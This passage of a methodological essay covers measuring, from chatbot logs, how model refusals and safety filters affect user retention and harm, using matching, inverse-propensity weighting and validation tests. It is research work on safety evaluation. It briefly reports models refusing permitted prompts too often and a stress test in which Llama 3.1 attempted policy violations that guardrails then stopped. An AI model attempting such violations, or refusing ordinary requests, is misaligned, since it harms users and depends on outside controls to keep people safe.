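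When Kireyev matched only conversations from different addresses, the estimate for this cell fell from 7.0 to 1.9 points (−3.5 to 7.3), so the positive result seems to come from persistent users. Across the whole panel, users retried or escalated the request in 78% of non-empty messages after a refusal. Kireyev concludes that the measured losses understate the loss of satisfied users. For an operator concerned with harm, the same finding means that some of the lost re-engagement was further attempts to get the refused content.

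Repeated users also weaken the argument that exact duplicates are fair lotteries. After a refusal, a user might argue in the same conversation or paste the request into a new one. Only pasting the request creates a duplicate, and it leaves the refused conversation with no further messages. Same-user pairs can therefore overrepresent abandoned refusals and exaggerate the loss. This is a form of the Z-dependence described earlier, because the pair might not exist if the model had answered the first time.

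In the three cells Kireyev checked, 77% to 84% of embedding matches paired two conversations from the same address. With only cross-user pairs, the losses grew from 11.9 to 27.6 points for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo and from 3.8 to 10.1 for the January 2024 one. These pairs are less similar in wording, so the increase may partly reflect worse matches.

### The model that refused too often

Llama-2-13b-chat refused 1,608 of 2,365 risky prompts, or 68%. For nearly half the prompts, the fitted chance of refusal was above 90%, which left few answered conversations to compare with the refusals. The main method gives an estimated loss of 24.5 points with an interval 23 points wide, and trimming reduces the estimate to 18.0. Kireyev excluded the cell because the estimate was too imprecise, and notes that logs may be least informative for the models whose refusals an operator most wants to study.

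### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Kireyev reports the Γ at which each result loses significance and treats values of 3 or more as strong. Six of the 13 cells exceed 3 under at least one type of matching.

Three of the six do so only under score matching: GPT-4o-mini on ordinary traffic (4.94), Vicuna-33b (4.22) and Koala-13b (3.13). Those thresholds offer little reassurance, because the analysis starts from equal odds within each pair, and for the Python request and the exam question the recorded text alone probably implies a ratio far above 3. In the GPT-4o-mini and Koala-13b cells, the main estimate also does not differ significantly from zero.

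The thresholds from embedding matching are more informative. They are 6.34 for the March 2023 GPT-4, 3.31 for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo and 3.21 for GPT-4o on ordinary traffic. But the test that produces them still treats pairs as independent, which is doubtful when the same users supply many of the pairs.

One possible hidden factor is a stylistic feature that the model responds to but the embedding misses, such as a marker of a jailbreak attempt. Another, only in LMSYS, is temperature, which users could change but the log did not record. People who adjust such settings may be more persistent than others, and the temperature itself can change how often a model refuses. In WildChat, at least 99.6% of conversations in every cell used the same temperature.

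Dates seem to matter less. The November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate on the sampled prompts rose from 8.4% in its first month to 25.4% by March 2024, but adding the date as a covariate changed the estimates in the three largest risky cells by at most 0.13 points.

### Uncertain labels and different kinds of refusal

Errors in labeling refusals can also bias the estimates. Kireyev's main judge and WildGuard, an open classifier, agreed on 89% of first replies. With WildGuard's labels alone, six of the seven significant losses remain significant, though the intervals don't account for users who appear more than once. The loss for Vicuna-13b shrinks from 7.1 to 1.8 points and is no longer significant. Llama-13b, a base model without safety training, goes from a gain of 0.3 points to a significant loss of 2.4, which weakens Kireyev's suggestion that only safety-tuned models lose users by refusing.

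The two judges disagree most about GPT-4o-mini on ordinary traffic. WildGuard classified 82% of the model's supposed refusals as compliance, perhaps because the model often declines part of a request and helps with the rest. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that partial compliance reduces users' negative perceptions by over 50% compared with flat refusals. A single estimate for "refusal" therefore depends on how the judge separates refusal from compliance.

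The penalty also varies with the length of the refusal. For the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, it was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones. Kireyev's main estimates average over the mix of refusals each model produced.

The figures also do not transfer easily to other services. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users most resemble the most active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Kireyev advises operators to run the method on their own logs instead of borrowing these numbers.

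### Pairs without reweighting

Kireyev does not use IPPW. The matched estimates are differences within pairs, with no correction for unequal chances of refusal, and the main estimate does not use pairs. IPPW would also estimate the effect across all the matched conversations, not only the refused ones.

Kireyev's models gave a refused copy of the hypnosis prompt a propensity of 0.559 and the answered copy 0.497, although the text was identical. To avoid overfitting, the procedure scores each conversation with a model trained on other conversations, so two copies can get different scores. IPPW would convert these scores into a 56% post-matching probability that the refused copy would be the one refused. If the two copies were otherwise alike, the correct probability is 50%, and IPPW would add a small error to a pair that needed no correction.

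Both scores may also be much too low, since the model refused nine of the ten copies. An error shared by both copies would cancel in IPPW, but it does not cancel in the main method. There, the answered copy has a weight of about 1 at a propensity of 0.497, but would have a weight of 9 at a propensity of 0.9.

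## Whether the correction works on deployment logs

No published study appears to have applied IPPW, or Pimentel and Huang's corrected reshuffling test, to the logs of an AI system. The closest is Kireyev's study of refusals. The evidence for IPPW consists of proofs, one health survey, and simulations with five covariates. Whether it would work on a deployment log depends on how well the log meets the conditions under which those results hold.

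### Overlap

Overlap fails for a filter with a fixed threshold and for a switch on a set date. Reweighting cannot fix this, and the software may not warn the analyst. In a pair that straddles the threshold, the assignment that happened had a probability of 1, so IPPW halves the observed difference. If the filter lowers harm by 10 percentage points in such pairs and the prompts are otherwise alike, the estimate is −5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues' rule for extreme probabilities would instead return the ordinary difference, including any bias from the gap in risk.

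Many services mix fixed rules with chance. A service might always filter prompts with risk scores above 0.9, never filter those below 0.3, and filter the rest when it has spare capacity. The analyst can then estimate the effect only for prompts scoring between 0.3 and 0.9, and should take those limits from the code rather than from fitted scores.

A middle band may also hold less information than you would expect from its size. Analysts measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each conversation's weight. It equals the number of conversations if all weights are equal, and it falls when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In two of the cells that Kireyev excluded, the effective sample size was 79 for 375 refusals by Claude-1 and 698 for 1,608 refusals by Llama-2-13b-chat.

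### Known probabilities

A log can meet this condition better than almost any medical dataset. If a router or rollout system draws a random number for each conversation, the operator can store the exact propensity score. The analysis is then close to Zhu and colleagues' simulations with true scores, in which IPPW's 95% intervals covered the true effect 92% to 98% of the time.

Perhaps few logs contain these probabilities today. Athey and colleagues write that technology firms do not routinely log the probability of showing each item, because calculating it takes a lot of compute when the catalogue is large. For a filter that is either on or off, the calculation takes very little compute.

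For refusals, the analyst can estimate the propensity by rerunning the prompt, but a handful of reruns is not enough. If a model refuses a prompt 10% of the time, ten reruns produce no refusals about 35% of the time. The estimated propensity is then zero, and if the logged reply was a refusal, IPPW divides by zero. With fifty reruns, the chance of seeing no refusals falls to about 0.5%.

A recorded probability can also be wrong. A router may record a 30% chance of using the careful model, while a fallback rule sends extra traffic there whenever the other model's servers are busy. If the record is right, about 3,000 of 10,000 such conversations should go to the careful model, with a standard deviation of 46. A count of 3,200 would show that the recorded probability is wrong. The analyst should repeat this check by hour and by account type, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in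 the total.

An analyst who has the true probabilities can also weight the conversations directly instead of matching them, which avoids Z-dependence. IPPW did better than direct weighting in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, but many of the scores there were close to 0 or 1. If the recorded probabilities all lie between, say, 0.2 and 0.8, the operator may not need IPPW.

### Probabilities estimated from text

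On present evidence, an analyst who estimates the probabilities from prompt text should not trust the resulting interval without a validation test.

Kireyev uses 1,025 covariates, far more than the three that Jin's theorem allows without a correction, so text covariates need one. But Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for estimated scores does not extend to flexible models. When they used boosted trees with only five covariates, their intervals covered the true effect 74% to 87% of the time.

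Adding an outcome model does not reliably improve coverage. When Zhu and colleagues augmented IPPW with linear outcome models, coverage fell in all six of their settings. In the worst setting, it fell from 79% to 58% because the intervals became shorter while the bias grew slightly. Heng and colleagues calculated that intervals from direct weighting with estimated scores would have to be 33% to 47% longer to reach 95% coverage. Working out the right length requires the true bias, which analysts don't know.

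The difficulty is smaller for filters than for refusals. If the service's software used a risk score, the account type, the date and a random draw to choose which conversations to filter, two conversations with the same score, account type and date were equally likely to be filtered, even if their text differed. The analyst can therefore leave the text out of the propensity model. But a model deciding whether to refuse processes the whole prompt, so any feature of the wording may be a confounder.

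If the analyst matches only exact copies of a prompt, sent to the same model with the same settings and context, they don't have to estimate any probabilities. But the result then applies only to prompts that people send repeatedly.

### Independence between matched sets

IPPW's standard error assumes that treatments in different matched sets are independent. Randomization inference holds outcomes fixed, so a user who behaves the same way in forty conversations does not violate this assumption if a separate random draw decided whether the filter was on in each one. The assumption fails if the service turns the filter on for a whole account, because a single decision then determines all forty treatments.

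Suppose the service assigns the filter by account, each account has 20 conversations, and the contributions of conversations in the same account to the estimate have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what the usual formula gives, so the true standard error is about 1.7 times the formula's value. A nominal 5% test using that formula rejects a true null hypothesis about 25% of the time.

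Repeat users can also cause problems when a separate draw assigns each conversation but the analyst has to estimate the assignment probabilities. A user's prompts tend to be similar, so the propensity model is likely to make the same error on all of them. In Kireyev's largest cell, 36,410 conversations came from 4,483 addresses. Grouping them by address increased the width of the 95% interval from 2.4 to 12.6 percentage points.

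The usual remedy is to add up each user's contributions and treat the total as one observation. This is awkward with matched sets because most sets include more than one user. If Ann shares a set with Bob, and Bob shares another with Carol, all three belong in one group. In a busy log, such chains can soon link most of the users.

Matching accounts with accounts avoids the chains. The covariates are then each account's history before the filter came on, and the outcome could be the number of harmful answers over the following week. Each account belongs to one set, so decisions about different accounts can be independent.

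In a coordinated campaign, thousands of accounts may send the same jailbreak prompt, and an engineer may respond by switching the filter on for all of them. The analyst should also treat these accounts as one unit, for example by grouping those whose prompts are nearly identical. Kireyev groups prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. If three campaigns supply most of a log's harmful requests, the log contains little independent evidence about harm, even with millions of conversations.

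### Interference between conversations

Chat logs probably violate the assumption of no interference whenever a filter blocks something that users want. Suppose 2,000 users each ask for the same harmful instructions, and each conversation has a 50% chance of getting a filter that always blocks them. The 1,000 users without the filter get the instructions and leave. Of the 1,000 blocked users, 400 open a new conversation and ask again. The filter blocks 200 of them again, and the other 200 get the instructions.

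The log now contains 1,200 filtered conversations with no harmful answers and 1,200 unfiltered ones that all ended in harm. An analyst who compares conversations concludes that the filter prevented 1,200 harmful answers. It actually prevented 800, because all 2,000 users would have received the instructions without it and 1,200 received them with it. IPPW also gives 1,200, because the coin was fair and there is nothing to reweight.

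Comparing users by their first conversation gives the right number for a filter that covers half the traffic. Of the users whose first conversation had the filter, 20% received a harmful answer, compared with 100% of the others. Across 1,000 users, that 80-point difference comes to 800 harmful answers prevented. If the operator turned the filter on everywhere, it would also apply when users came back, and it would prevent all 2,000 harmful answers.

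Grouping by user corrects the standard errors for repeat users but, as Kireyev notes, does not remove interference. An operator can gauge interference within accounts by comparing how often an account sends a near-copy of its request within a day of a block and within a day of an answer. If the two rates are similar, this interference is probably small. If users resend far more often after a block, the analyst should use the account as the unit and count harm over a period long enough to include the retries.

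### Rare harms

When the harm rate in a log is 1 in 10,000, very few conversations determine the estimate. Suppose a filter halves that rate, and the log yields 500,000 matched pairs in which each conversation was equally likely to be filtered. On average, 50 unfiltered conversations and 25 filtered ones end in harm, so the estimate depends on 75 conversations out of a million. It is (25 − 50)/500,000, or 5 fewer harmful answers per 100,000 conversations. The standard error is about √75/500,000, or 1.7 per 100,000, which puts the estimate 2.9 standard errors from zero.

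One large weight can change this conclusion. In a pair, IPPW multiplies a harmful outcome by 1/(2p), where p is the probability of the assignment that happened. If p is 0.05, one harmful answer counts as ten:

| Where the harmful answer with a weight of 10 falls | Estimate per 100,000 | Standard error | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (all weights are 1) | −5.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
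| Among the 50 unfiltered ones | −6.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Among the 25 filtered ones | −3.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

In the last row, a single event turns a clear result into an inconclusive one. The analyst can see the loss of precision by computing the effective sample size for the harmful events alone. With one weight of 10 and 74 weights of 1, the 75 events have an effective sample size of about 41. The effective sample size for all million conversations would hardly change, so it would not reveal the loss.

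Weights can be larger still. With the weight of 181 from the earlier example, one harmful answer would outweigh the other 74 combined.

The rule for extreme probabilities would reset these weights to 1 and bring back the bias they were meant to remove. Because the threshold can determine the result, the analyst should choose it before looking at outcomes and report the estimate under several alternatives. A finer outcome, such as a harm score from 0 to 10, would base the estimate on more conversations, but this helps only if the lower scores measure something the operator cares about.

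### Measuring harm in both groups

To judge a filter, reviewers should grade what reached the user in both groups, because there isn't always a model answer to grade. The operator can store a draft answer that the filter blocks, but if the filter blocks the prompt itself, as the input filter in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* does, the model never writes an answer.

Evaluating a new model version that runs behind a guardrail requires measuring attempted violations, not just completed ones. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports stress tests in which Llama 3.1 attempted a violation 82% of the time but completed one only 41% of the time, because external controls stopped the rest. Counting only completed violations would attribute the guardrail's effect to the model.

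Services with many conversations usually need an automated judge, and its errors can make an intervention appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a filter blocks 5% of conversations, all of them harmless, so the true rate of harm is 10 per 100,000 with or without it. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers, wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, and never flags the filter's block notices.

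| Per 100,000 conversations | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge catches | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 100 | 95 |
| Total flagged | 109 | 104 |

The filter appears to prevent 5 harmful answers per 100,000, as many as the effective filter prevented in the last example. With 5 million conversations in each group, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so the filter would pass a significance test even though it does nothing. IPPW cannot correct this, because the two groups are perfectly comparable and only the grading differs.

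Human review removes most of this error. With 500,000 conversations in each group, the judge flags about 1,065. Reviewers who don't know which group a conversation came from can read all the flagged conversations, and they would find about 45 harmful answers in each group.

Missed harms are harder to check. The judge misses one harm per 100,000 conversations here, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 randomly sampled unflagged conversations, on average, to find one. They should instead sample mainly from unflagged conversations with high risk scores, and compare the miss rates in the two groups.

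The record of who got the treatment may also contain errors. Software can log exactly when a filter was applied, but identifying refusals requires labeling the replies. The keyword detector in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* recorded three refusals of harmless prompts by the unfiltered model, but one of them was a normal answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

Kireyev tested how many labels would have to be wrong to reverse a result. For the January 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, a formula gave a threshold of 31.5% of the labelled refusals, assuming that none of the users behind the mislabelled ones had continued. When Kireyev flipped the labels and reran the whole analysis, the sign reversed at 17.6%. A formula can therefore overstate how robust a result is, although 17.6% is still 3.9 times the rate at which a second judge disagreed with the labels.

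### Which conversations the average covers

The matched units give the average effect over all traffic only if the match keeps all traffic. In the running example, the 800 pairs give an estimate of −6.25 points instead of −2.8. The analyst can correct this by giving the high-risk pairs a total weight of 0.2 and the low-risk pairs a total weight of 0.8, to match the shares of high-risk and low-risk traffic in the log. The estimate is then −2.8 on average, with a standard error of about 0.69 points, compared with 0.52 for the full match.

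Reweighting can't correct for conversations that have no partners. If a service always filters 5% of its traffic and 8% of those conversations end in harm, their harm rate without the filter could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the effect on them lies between −92 and +8 points. If the average effect on the other 95% is −2 points, the effect on all traffic lies between −6.5 and −1.5 points, so the operator can tell that the filter reduces harm overall but not exactly by how much.

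An average over conversations counts a user with forty conversations forty times, while an average over matched accounts gives each user equal weight. The two averages may differ widely if heavy users are also the ones who look for ways around the filter. The analyst can recover the average over conversations by weighting each account by its number of conversations, as long as the filter doesn't change that number.

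### A procedure for the analyst

1. Write down the decision the operator faces, the average effect it requires, the unit of analysis and the definition of harm.
2. Read the code that assigned the intervention, and ask who could override it. If a threshold or date fixed every assignment, stop and use a design for that case, such as regression discontinuity. If the log lacks an input to the decision that may also predict harm, look for an instrument. Otherwise, present any estimate only with a sensitivity analysis.
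3. Find the level at which the service made each decision. If it decided by account, match accounts, and group those that belong to the same campaign.
4. Obtain the assignment probabilities. Use recorded ones if they pass the calibration check, reruns if the same model is still available, and a fitted model only as a last resort.
5. Form the matched sets without looking at outcomes. Count the sets with extreme probabilities and choose the rule for handling them. If much of the traffic that the decision concerns has no partners, narrow the question or report bounds.
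6. Count the harmful events in both groups together, without splitting them by treatment. Detecting a halving of the harm rate with 80% power takes about 70 events when the groups are equal in size and the weights are equal, and more otherwise. If there are too few, stop and collect more data.
7. Run the whole pipeline on a problem with a known answer, as described below. If it fails, stop.
8. Have reviewers check the flagged conversations without knowing their group, then compute the IPPW estimate, the ordinary difference and direct weighting. If they disagree by more than their standard errors can explain, find the matched sets responsible before drawing a conclusion.
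9. Report the estimate with the conversations it covers, the effective number of harmful events and a sensitivity analysis for hidden factors.

Kireyev advises operators to repeat such an analysis regularly, for example every quarter, because users and prompts change.

### Testing the method against a known answer

Ordinary diagnostics can look normal even when an estimate is wrong. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, scoring how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects the way it reaches its answers. Evaluators often compute this score only on problems the model solved correctly. The score on all problems was 0.507. Weighting the solved problems by the inverse of their estimated chance of being solved gave 0.564, which removed only 23% of the error from using solved problems alone. A more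 flexible model of that chance removed 34%. Neither the weights, which were all at most 3.83, nor the effective sample size of 472 indicated a problem.

An operator who has run a randomised rollout can test IPPW by hiding the randomisation. Take a rollout with 20,000 conversations in which a fair coin gave half the filter, so that each group has 2,000 high-risk and 8,000 low-risk conversations. The operator then discards conversations at random, at rates that depend on their risk and treatment:

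| Conversations | In the rollout | Share kept | Left in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, filtered | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 |
| High risk, unfiltered | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Low risk, filtered | 8,000 | 5% | 400 |
| Low risk, unfiltered | 8,000 | 95% | 7,600 |

The remaining log has the same counts as the running example. At the harm rates used there, the filter appears to raise harm by about 4.6 points in this log, while the full rollout shows a drop of about 2.8 points. Half of the conversations at each risk level are kept, so the mix of prompts and the average effect stay the same apart from chance. An analyst who doesn't know the discard rates then runs the full procedure, and the operator compares the result with the rollout's. The rollout's estimate has a standard error of about 0.26 points, so the two estimates need not agree exactly.

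Withholding the risk score makes the test harder because the analyst has to infer the assignment from the prompt text. But the operator created all the confounding from one known variable, so the test doesn't cover hidden factors in the service's real decisions. To include those, the operator can replace the rollout's unfiltered group with unfiltered conversations from similar accounts outside the rollout. The analyst then has to adjust for any real differences between the two kinds of account.

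A single rollout shows whether one estimate came close. To measure how often the intervals cover the true effect, the operator needs many datasets with a known effect. Heng and colleagues built their simulations by fixing both potential outcomes of every unit and redrawing only the treatments. An operator can do the same with real prompts, accounts and dates:

1. Give every conversation a Y(1) and a Y(0), with realistic harm rates that depend on the text, so that the true average effect is known.
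2. Draw the treatments from a rule like the service's own, including assignment by account if the service uses it.
3. Estimate the probabilities, form new matched sets and compute the IPPW interval.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times, and count how often the interval contains the true effect.

The test would miss Z-dependence if it reused the same matched sets in every run. With 1,000 runs, a method with true coverage of 95% should show coverage between about 93.6% and 96.4%. A bias of half a standard error would lower coverage to about 92%, so the test can detect it. The operator can then add judge errors, retries after a block and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, one at a time, to see which makes the intervals fail.
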